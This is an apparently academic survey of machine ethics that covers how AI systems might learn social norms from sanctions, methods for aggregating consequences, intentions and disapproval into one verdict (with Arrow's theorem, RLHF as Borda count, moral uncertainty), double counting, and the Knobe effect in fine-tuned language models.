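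*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as something like a language model. The person takes in a situation and relevant memories, predicts what "a person such as I" would do, and then does it. The paper defines a sanction, without using points, as information from other people that makes an act less likely in a given context. Under a stricter definition, the information must also reverse which of two options is more likely.

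In one example, Alice has an apple and a banana in front of her and would choose the apple with a probability of 0.7. She then remembers hearing someone scold a colleague for eating an apple in the same room, and the probability falls to 0.2. The scolding works as a sanction on Alice's behaviour, although nobody has punished her.

In reinforcement learning, a penalty is a number that the designer usually specifies and the agent tries to avoid. In Leibo and colleagues' account, people learn from their culture which words and gestures express disapproval. Bystanders also play a larger role. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it and loses nothing, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers and may vote or criticise accordingly. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model can also learn from sanctions on others, but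 its designers had to specify in advance which events were sanctions and how large a penalty each carried.

On this theory, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, and the convention extends to people who are mostly strangers to one another. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it because of precedent, so a single scolding does not establish a norm.

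The definition of a sanction is too broad if taken alone. If a stranger warns Alice that the apple is rotten, the warning also makes her choose the banana, but nobody has disapproved of anything. Leibo and colleagues also describe sanctions as conveying approval or disapproval, which excludes the warning. A program using their definition would still need a way to recognise disapproval.

They argue that their theory is simpler than reward-based theories, but accept that those theories can explain many of the same facts. They also conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms by watching sanctions. Researchers have begun to test whether today's language models can learn norms this way.

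### Rules that the sanction does not name

People who disapprove often go quiet or stop cooperating, so an offender may not know which rule they broke. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could learn a rule from this kind of sanction. A newcomer discussed exam questions with two other language-model agents that already followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a star symbol or writing "plok" for "therefore". The two agents shared their answers if the newcomer's message followed the rule; otherwise, the newcomer received only "No response."

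The researchers used 48 such rules, chosen so that the newcomer was unlikely to know them from its training. Over 50 questions, it mostly watched at first and then took part more and more. With only a memory of the last ten discussions, it largely failed to follow the rules, even when the researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They then added a second model, which edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs for this "normative module":

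| Module | How it edits a message |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes it resemble the established agents' conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes the rule to be, then applies its best guess |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that followed the rule with ones that met a refusal, then applies the rule it infers |

Direct Edit worked best, following the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit ranged from 6 to 63 per cent, depending on the language model it used. Rules that required a small addition, such as a symbol, were much easier to follow than rules that required using a word an exact number of times, which the modules followed only 17 per cent of the time. Even similar rules could give very different results. With one language model, Direct Edit followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix"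 62 per cent of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time.

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real rule, the more of these habits it also copied. In one case, where the rule was to include a lightning bolt, the module's written description correctly mentioned the bolt but also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

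Copying remained common when it used up limited space. The researchers limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the module about the limit, and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With the language model that had done best, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but in research that Wynn and colleagues cite, they copied fewer when copying had a downside.

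The results for Direct Edit are weak evidence about whether models understand norms, because its instructions were to match the patterns in the conversations. The Contrastive module was a fairer test, because it received messages that had met a refusal and instructions to find the smallest rule that explained the difference. It still copied habits, but fewer than Direct Edit did. Most of the models were fairly small, so stronger ones might do better.

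None of the modules planned experiments to find the rule. If the rule requires only one of eight candidate behaviours, a newcomer can identify it in three messages by including half of the remaining candidates each time. Wynn and colleagues recommend designs that test whether the group would have refused a message without a particular behaviour. A causal model can be used to answer the same kind of counterfactual question about Suzy's rock.

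### Custom and morality

A program that predicted a community's sanctions perfectly would still know only what the community punishes, which sometimes includes harmless or admirable behaviour. If neighbours reliably shun anyone who shelters a refugee, the Classifier Norm Model rewards an agent for shunning them too. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for studying real societies, which have such norms, but it would be a serious defect in a machine that people rely on for moral judgement.

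One objection to learning from sanctions is that the machine learns custom rather than morality. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes a common distinction, in which people follow social norms on condition that others who matter to them follow or approve of those norms, whereas moral norms are often considered unconditional. A person can still think cruelty is wrong when everyone around them approves of it, but a classifier retrained on that community's sanctions would stop classifying cruelty as wrong.

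Sanctions can mislead a program about what people value. According to *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, people often follow norms they do not endorse. If many people shun a neighbour only because they expect others to, a program that learns from sanctions could conclude that most of them disapprove of the neighbour when few do.

One reply is that even arbitrary customs can be useful. Köster and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using a simulated world where agents forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acts slowly, so agents have trouble learning which berry made them ill. A taboo on the poisonous berry helps because other agents punish the eater at once. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to enforce and obey the rules faster and more reliably. The published version,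 *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that apparently pointless rules can indirectly improve a group's welfare by helping its members learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

This is a good reason not to dismiss every pointless rule, but it does not answer the objection. The harmless taboo helped because the group also had a useful one to enforce. A taboo on medicine might give agents the same practice at enforcing rules but make them ill. The researchers also set the taboos, so their agents did not have to work out which rules deserved support.

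In Leibo and colleagues' theory, norms can change through collective action, and people often demand reform by appealing to a shared identity. Someone criticised for sheltering refugees might remind the neighbours that they think of themselves as hospitable. A program that had learned both the norm of hospitality and the norm against sheltering refugees could detect the conflict. But if it had learned only from sanctions, it could tell which norm people enforced more strongly, not which one they ought to keep.

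Sometimes a program only needs to learn the custom, as when a delivery robot learns which side of a corridor people walk on and needs no further justification for keeping to it. But to decide whether a taboo protects anyone, a program needs evidence from outside the record of sanctions. In the berry world, agents can punish eating either berry in the same way, and only a model of how the berries affect health shows which taboo prevents harm.

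## Rules for combining the three into one evaluation

A machine in the berry world might represent that a berry is harmless, that the group punishes anyone who eats it, and that one agent ate it to provoke the others. The machine needs a rule for combining these three facts into a single verdict on the act. Different rules can give different verdicts on the same facts, so choosing a rule is partly a moral decision.

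### Stages and kinds of aggregation

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides a machine's moral decision-making into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and works out how good or bad the option is. In moral assessment, it classifies the options as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. In moral decision, it picks one of the permissible options, perhaps on practical grounds such as efficiency.

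Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing the post respects a norm about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and gives people access to a work in the public domain, but violates the norm. If the program counts favourable features, leaving the post up has two and removing it has one. If the program considers only the feature it treats as decisive for each option, both options come out negative and tie. The assessment stage can also change the result. A rule that requires two favourable features permits only leaving the post up, while a rule that lets any unfavourable feature veto an option permits neither.

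Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish three operations that people often call "aggregation". Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall value. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible circumstances or moral views, usually by weighting each by its probability. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

One of Baum and Slavkovik's conditions for value aggregation is that adding a good feature to an option must raise its value. Summing the features' values meets this condition, but averaging them may not. If an option has one feature worth 4, adding a second good feature worth 2 lowers the average to 3.

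### Three options

Suppose a machine must choose between two rescue plans and doing nothing. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Net lives saved | Probability that whoever chose it would intend harm | Share of the community that disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each column already involves some aggregation. The first adds up lives, the second expresses an observer's uncertainty about a motive, and the third pools the opinions of many people.

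A program that considers only consequences picks B. If it first rejects any option with more than a 50% chance of intended harm, it picks A. If it also rejects any option that a majority disapproves of, only C is left.

### Adding and multiplying

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another at a fixed rate. It assumes that the scores are comparable and that the importance of one criterion does not depend on the others. The 2015 trolley model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combines lives and intentions in this way. In the example, its two formulas give A, B and C lives scores of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.50, and intention scores of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.89. The table shows the weighted sums.

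| Weight on intention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

B scores highest only if the weight on intention is below about 0.06. A scores highest from there up to about 0.75, and C above that. At the researchers' fitted weight of 0.8, doing nothing scores slightly higher than saving four people. But they fitted the model to ratings of single acts, and their participants never chose between options like these. The example is meant to show how sensitive a weighted sum can be to its weights, not to recommend any of the three options.

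The model has no term for disapproval. If the other two criteria have equal weight, subtracting 0.15 times the share of people who disapprove is enough to bring A down to the level of C.

Multiplying the scores makes a very low score on one criterion hard to offset. The product of the lives and intention scores is 0.62 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.45 for C, so A ranks first. If the program also multiplies by the share of people who do not disapprove, A falls to 0.18 and C to 0.40, so C ranks first.

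A product depends heavily on where each scale has its zero. If the program uses the net number of lives instead of the lives score, C gets zero because it saves nobody, and A ranks first even when disapproval counts. Negative numbers cause a worse problem. If the program multiplies net lives by the probability that the agent did not intend harm, an act with a net loss of five lives scores −4.5 when that probability is 0.9 but −0.5 when it is 0.1, so the act scores better when the agent probably intended harm.

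A designer who wants intention to matter more when more is at stake can keep the sum and add an interaction term, such as a penalty for intended harm that grows with the number of people harmed. The designer then has to decide how fast the penalty grows.

### Minimum standards and strict orders

A threshold is a minimum standard that no other merit can offset. The rule against probable intended harm would exclude B even if B saved 5,000 lives instead of 5. This suits a designer who believes that people have rights that no benefit to others can override, but it makes small differences near the threshold decisive. The rule excludes B if the probability of intended harm is 0.51, but B is the best option if the probability is 0.49. The result is just as sensitive to the limit on disapproval. The program picks A if the limit is 75 per cent of people and C if it is 65 per cent.

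Thresholds can also exclude every option. If 55 per cent of people disapproved of doing nothing, no option would pass. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a machine in this position might choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or put off the decision.

A lexical rule applies criteria in strict order. For example, it might reject options that probably involve intended harm and then choose the one that saves the most lives. The doctrine of double effect is similar, because no benefit can make up for a bad aim. If the rule compares exact scores instead of using a pass mark, the first criterion decides almost every case. A program that first minimises the probability of intended harm picks C, because 0 is less than 0.1, and would count the four lives only if the probabilities were exactly tied.

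*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) relaxes the order by letting several moral theories share a rank. In its example, stealing insulin is better under a utilitarian theory, while waiting is better under an absolutist one. The program follows whichever theory ranks higher, but if the two share a rank, it needs another method to settle the conflict.

### Criteria as voters

A program can avoid scores by treating each criterion as a voter that ranks the options. In the example, consequences rank them B, A, C, intention ranks them C, A, B, and disapproval ranks them C, B, A. C beats both others by two votes to one, and B beats A by the same margin. A therefore comes last, although it won the weighted sum over most of the range of weights.

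The vote needs no common unit, but it ignores the size of the differences. B beats A because it saves one more life and slightly fewer people disapprove of it, although B is nine times as likely to involve intended harm.

Majority voting may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose observers suspect that someone who did nothing wanted the people dead, which raises C's probability of intended harm from 0 to 0.2. The ranking by intention is now A, C, B. B still beats A and C still beats B, but A now beats C, so every option loses to another.

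Such cycles occur in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters that rank language models. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The researchers found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they searched many sets of criteria, so this does not mean that a typical comparison is cyclic.

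The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists his conditions, which for criteria amount to the following:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the rule.
- The overall comparison of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
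- No single criterion always gets its way.

With two or more criteria and at least three options, no rule that combines rankings into one consistent overall ranking can meet all four conditions. A lexical rule based on exact scores breaks the last condition, because its first criterion decides the order of any two options that score differently on it.

The Borda count breaks the condition about comparing two options, because adding another option can change the order of the existing ones. It gives an option one point for every option that each criterion ranks below it, so in the original example C gets 4 points, B gets 3 and A gets 2. Gordienko and colleagues ranked models by their average position, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Adding the weak model Llama-2 to one list moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

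Another solution is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. An odd number of such rankings cannot produce a cycle. The three rankings in the example are not single-peaked, because each puts a different option last. If the community disapproved of B more than A, they would fit the line B, A, C, and the suspicion about doing nothing could no longer create a cycle. A designer can check whether rankings are single-peaked but cannot assume they will be, since Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

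### Units and scales

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, because the sum uses how much better one option is, not only which is better. The amounts must be comparable, however, and changing the scale of one criterion can change the verdict. For example, doubling the constant in the trolley model's lives formula from 0.3 to 0.6 has the same effect as counting every life twice. With the weight on intention still at 0.8, A now scores 0.83 and C 0.81, so the choice switches from doing nothing to saving four people. People therefore learn little from a weight on intention unless they also know the scales.

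Some criteria may not have a scale that supports addition. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three types:

| Scale | What is meaningful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Options ranked from best to worst |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these, plus a true zero and "twice as much" | Length |

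The number of lives saved has a true zero, but a verdict such as "very socially inappropriate" may only rank an action relative to others. Coding "somewhat inappropriate" and "very inappropriate" as 1 and 2 gives the same order as coding them as 1 and 10, but the two codings can make a weighted sum favour different options.

A program could combine such criteria by reducing the number of lives to a ranking, but this throws away information. It could instead turn the ranking of appropriateness into numbers, for instance by counting how many options rank lower, but this is arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to show that no acceptable rule can combine different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation. Their reply allows many rules but does not single one out, so a designer who accepts it still has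 to justify a particular conversion.

### Leaving options unranked

A more modest rule ranks options only when the criteria do not conflict. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* defends Strong Pareto, under which one option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. This principle ranks none of the three options, because each is better than every other in at least one respect. It would still let the program reject a plan that saved three lives with a 0.2 probability of intended harm and 80 per cent disapproval, since A is better in every respect.

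The rule needs no weights or common scale, but it often gives no verdict. A program that advises people could report the conflict, whereas a self-driving car has to choose, and doing nothing is usually one of the disputed options.

When Strong Pareto does not rank A and C, the reason could be that neither is at least as good as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, favour the view that in many such cases one option is at least as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which, because several ways of weighing the criteria are acceptable. A program can apply this idea by calculating the verdict for every acceptable weight and reporting only the verdicts that hold for all of them. If the acceptable weights on intention run from 0.3 to 0.7, A comes out ahead at every weight. If they run from 0.6 to 0.9, the program cannot decide between A and C, but it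 can still reject B.

### Where the weights come from

Designers can set the weights themselves. Anyone can then inspect the choice and object to it, but a designer who has already seen the options can pick a weight that gives the result they prefer, such as 0.7 for A or 0.8 for C. Publishing the range of weights over which a verdict holds would make this harder to hide.

Fitting the weights to human ratings replaces the designer's opinion with evidence about what people think. That evidence can be limited, as it was for the trolley model's 0.8, and even a good fit only describes people's judgements.

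Developers of language models do something similar on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. It therefore tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, although nobody's opinion has changed.

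In practice, a reward model cannot score each answer independently. The simplest kind scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights, and consequences, intention and disapproval could be combined the same way. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every person prefers the first. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous one wrong.

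Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half the population prefers each answer, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or two groups may hold strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to distinguish these cases.

### Uncertainty about moral theories

Weights could also represent doubt about which moral theory is right. A consequentialist theory judges the options by lives saved, while another might judge them by what the agent intends. Someone unsure can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The standard method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, then adds the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness.

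Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply this idea to programs that learn from rewards. In their version of the side-track case, throwing the switch scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5 under a utilitarian theory. Under a deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent actively causes, throwing the switch scores −1 and leaving it alone scores 0. With the standard method, the program throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. But the deontological theory would lead to the same choices if throwing the switch scored −10, and nothing in either theory determines which score is right. With a score of −10, the program would need a credence above 0.71 to throw the switch.

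Because of this sensitivity to scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can have far too much influence, a problem known as fanaticism. A theory with a credence of 0.01 that scores an act at −1,000 contributes −10 to the total, which outweighs the benefit of saving five lives.

Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. Their first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for or against actions and multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. The voting is learned and becomes tactical. In the basic trolley case, each theory's whole budget goes to the action it ranks highest, so the theory with more credence wins whether two people or ten are in danger.

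Nash voting also misses compromises. In another case, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. Pushing ranks highest under the utilitarian theory and doing nothing ranks highest under the deontological theory, while switching is tolerable under both. Nash voting almost never selects switching.

Their other method, variance voting, uses the theories' real preferences and divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten then makes no difference, and the program finds the compromise when credences are similar. However, adding an option that neither theory favours can change the result. If the program faces only the side-track case with five people in danger and has two actions, it throws the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding a "doomsday"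 button, which the utilitarian theory scores at −300 and the deontological theory at −10, raises the required credence to about 0.89, because the difference between one death and five becomes tiny on the utilitarian scale. Nash voting does not have this flaw, but each method lacks a desirable property that the other has, as Arrow's theorem would suggest.

Later work lets the weights change with the situation. In *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), a firefighting robot must choose between saving scarce insulin in the left-hand room and a patient in the right-hand room. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade will last, which the robot has little time to work out. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence given to utilitarianism for the left-hand room. If the original credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and the reliability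 of the utilitarian estimate is 0.1, the adjusted credences for that room are about 0.13 and 0.87.

Because credences can now differ between options, the program can reject an option that every theory scores highest. In one version, act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences, scores the left-hand room at 1 and the right-hand room at 0. A theory that uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere scores them at 4 and 3. Both theories score the left-hand room higher, but the right-hand room has the higher total, 2.61 against 2.2.

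Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the verdict. Dividing the second theory's scores by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, yet the left-hand room then wins by 0.76 to 0.26, so the reversal depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubt about the blockade also seems to be a reason to have less confidence in the prediction, not in the moral theory that uses it.

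### Asking people to decide

Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, so designers may prefer to let the public decide. Baum and Slavkovik describe this as the appeal of social aggregation, which lets a machine follow what people collectively want without anyone settling the philosophical dispute. Halpern and colleagues add the practical argument that training on feedback from people who disagree already combines their opinions, so developers should openly choose how to combine them and compare that method with alternatives.

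Baum and Slavkovik object that social aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere, because somebody must still decide whose opinion counts, how to collect and weigh the opinions, and which procedure to use. In the example, suppose the 70 per cent who disapprove of A come from a survey of 100 people. If the designers add 50 people from the area where the rescue would take place, and only five of them disapprove, then 75 out of 150 disapprove. This is no longer a majority, so a program that rejects any option a majority disapproves of switches from C to A.

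The procedure matters even when everyone agrees who should take part. Halpern and colleagues compare an outcome worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding the utilities ranks the two outcomes equally, while multiplying them ranks the first higher. When majority preferences form a cycle, one method they discuss chooses at random with calculated probabilities. For the cycle between A, B and C, it would give each option a one-in-three chance. That treats the criteria evenly, but a third of the time the machine would choose the option that probably involves intended harm.

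These objections do not justify letting designers decide alone. People who disagree about A may still accept the result of a procedure they consider fair. They have less reason to accept the result if a company chose the weights in private. Baum and Slavkovik accept social aggregation if designers state their assumptions and let others challenge them.

They also argue that some choices should not be decided by vote. Someone who believes nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block "Napalm Girl", whatever most users think. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that each person should have the final say on certain matters like this. He also proved that no rule can always guarantee this along with other desirable conditions, so designers must decide which matters to leave to the individual.

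## Why the three categories are not independent

Rules that add or multiply scores for consequences, intention and disapproval usually treat each score as separate information. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a theory of permissibility that combines utility and intention with a "noisy-or" rule, which gives each input an independent chance of producing the verdict. If two inputs each have a chance of 0.5, the combined chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But if both inputs reflect the same fact, the chance should still be 0.5. Consequences, intentions and sanctions overlap in several ways, so a program that combines them can easily count one fact twice.

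### Sanctions are also consequences

A fine is a consequence of an act, so a program that lists the act's consequences may already include it. Suppose an act has a benefit of 10, a harm of 6 and an expected fine of 3. The total is +1, so the program recommends the act. If the program also subtracts a norm penalty of 3 because people disapprove of the act, the total falls to −2 and the program rejects it.

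Whether this is a mistake depends on what the norm penalty measures. If the designer estimated it from the fines people pay, the program has counted the fine twice. If it measures something else, such as how much the agent minds breaking the norm, −2 may be correct. A designer can check by setting the chance of a fine to zero and considering whether the norm penalty should still apply. If it shouldn't, the penalty measures only the fine.

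The program can also count harm twice. People often disapprove of an act because of the harm it does, so a penalty for disapproval may repeat part of the 6 that the program has already subtracted. The fine may not belong in the total, because somebody receives the money. If the program is adding up everyone's welfare, the payment cancels out and the act scores +4.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of Louis's bomb, Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. This utility function works for predicting what Louis will do. But if a program used it to judge the bombing, the only thing wrong with killing Rufus would be that Louis might go to jail.

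Developers who use language models to grade answers have a similar problem. They often list criteria and add up the ones an answer meets. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. Another answer is less informative but scores higher, because three overlapping criteria all reward its recommendation.

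### Sanctions depend on intentions

Many communities punish deliberate wrongdoing more than accidents. Suppose people reproach 90 per cent of those who take a shirt from a shop on purpose and 20 per cent of those who walk out because they forgot they were wearing it. A program that learns from these reproaches, and can tell the two groups apart, gives them disapproval scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Because the difference is entirely due to intention, the program penalises thieves twice for the same intention if it also applies a separate penalty for bad intentions.

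If the program cannot tell thieves from people who forgot, it gives everyone the same score. When three quarters of the people in its records are thieves, that score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73. Sharon, who forgot, gets a score that mostly reflects other people's intentions. A separate credit for her innocence would help, but the right amount would depend on how many thieves were in the records and on the society, since some societies give intentions little or no weight.

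### Norms affect judgements of intention

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a norm can change what an agent intends, because the program may compare the agent's act with the act society regards as moral. In their example of the ruined shoes, an agent who saves George counts as also intending to protect the shoes only if the program compares that act with the moral one, saving Tom and Jim.

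If the shoes had been safe either way, saving Tom and Jim would have been worth 20 − 1 = 19, more than the 9 for saving George, so the agent would have saved Tom and Jim. The agent's beliefs and desires are the same whether or not the program considers that act, and the only addition is the norm. If the program penalises the agent for this selfish aim and again for breaking the norm, it counts the norm twice.

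Social expectations can also remove an intention. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that would impress his girlfriend instead of one that would please his parents. Both pay $1,000. If the program compares his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if people expected him to take the other job and the program compares his choice with that, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

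People judge intention differently depending on whether an effect is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. The chairman says he cares only about profit and not at all about the programme's effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77 per cent said he had not helped intentionally.

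Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who did not care whether an order put soldiers in danger or rescued them. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional.

*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The difference was even larger: 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional, and 92.5 per cent said the help was not. The pattern is therefore well established, but its cause is still disputed. Some researchers think that the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral, while others think that people infer attitudes the story doesn't state. People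 may compare the chairman's attitude with the one he ought to have. He ought to be reluctant to harm the environment, so his indifference makes him seem too willing. He also ought to want to help it, so the same indifference makes him seem not willing enough.

The deletion test does not reproduce this pattern. The chairman would have approved the programme even if it had no effect on the environment, so under that test he intended neither the harm nor the help. A program designed to predict people's answers must therefore let whether the outcome is good or bad affect its intention score. If it then adds that score to a separate score for the outcome, it counts the harm twice.

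### The same pattern in language models

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the Knobe effect inside three small open models. They compared pretrained versions, which had learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each version rated from 0 to 10 how intentional a side effect was in 40 stories where it was bad and 40 where it was good. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for bad side effects.

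| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, after replacing one layer's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study of 22 people, which used 20 of the same stories, the gap was 3.15. For a larger Gemma model, the gap rose from 0.39 before fine-tuning to 6.07 afterwards.

For the last column, the researchers ran each story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. They replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the pretrained model's, then let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They repeated this for every layer, and the table gives the best result. They concluded that the bias is concentrated in the middle and later layers.

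The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so replacing the activity at one layer also discards the effects of fine-tuning in all earlier layers. The pretrained models' average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, so their small gaps may reflect a poor grasp of the question rather than unbiased judgement. The replacement had little effect on average scores across four general tests, but Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell by almost ten percentage points.

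Removing the pattern does not always improve a model. A model that predicts public opinion needs the pattern, but one that supplies an intention score to a larger calculation may be better without it, because the calculation already includes the harm.

### Acts, agents and communities

The three inputs can also describe different things: consequences may describe the act, intentions the agent and social sanctions the community. Suppose a witness truthfully identifies a burglar, but only out of spite, and the neighbours despise informers. A program might add 10 for the good the testimony does and subtract 8 for the spite and 4 for the neighbours' disapproval. The total of −2 seems to count against testifying, yet testifying is right, and silence would not make the witness any less spiteful.

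McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, distinguishes between evaluating acts, rules, motives and character traits. He argues that judging by outcomes is most plausible when the question is what to do, and much less plausible when it is what to feel. Admiring the spiteful witness might encourage others to come forward, but this would not make the witness admirable.

### When sanctions define wrongness

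A program cannot justify punishing someone because the act was wrong if its only reason for calling the act wrong is that people punish it. That reasoning is circular. Anderson's definition of obligation has the same problem if "sanction" means the punishment people actually impose. Mill can avoid it only if something other than punishment, such as general welfare, determines who ought to be punished.

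Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives almost the same definition. The definition is circular if someone uses it to show that the sanctions are deserved, but not as an account of social norms, because precedent can explain why people sanction particular behaviour.

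The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a theory with a similar structure, on which acts are right because God wills them. This theory implies that torturing children for fun would be right if God willed it. Likewise, a program that defines wrongness by sanctions has to classify sheltering refugees as wrong wherever people punish it. A defender of this definition could limit it to sanctions against harmful acts. But then the harm explains why the acts are wrong, and the program could use harm directly.

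In a program that learns, the circle can become a feedback loop. If the program uses its records to judge what is wrong, punishes it, and then adds those punishments to the records, it will treat its past mistakes as evidence. Designers can leave the program's own punishments out of its training data, but it could still learn from people who had copied it.

### One utility function

A designer could put everything that matters into a single utility function to avoid double counting. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" a moral theory. They take whatever the theory says makes an act wrong and count it as making the outcome worse. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to their own lies. A bad motive or a broken norm could enter the function in the same way.

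Douglas Portmore defends this approach because it keeps what many people find attractive in utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can always permit the act whose outcome the agent has most reason to prefer, without permitting people to kill for a slightly larger total of pleasure. It can do this by ranking outcomes differently for different people. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander should prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe should prefer to keep his promise because he has a special responsibility for it.

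Programmers have a more practical reason to use the method. Decision theory requires a utility function, so converting a moral theory into one lets a program apply the theory when outcomes are uncertain.

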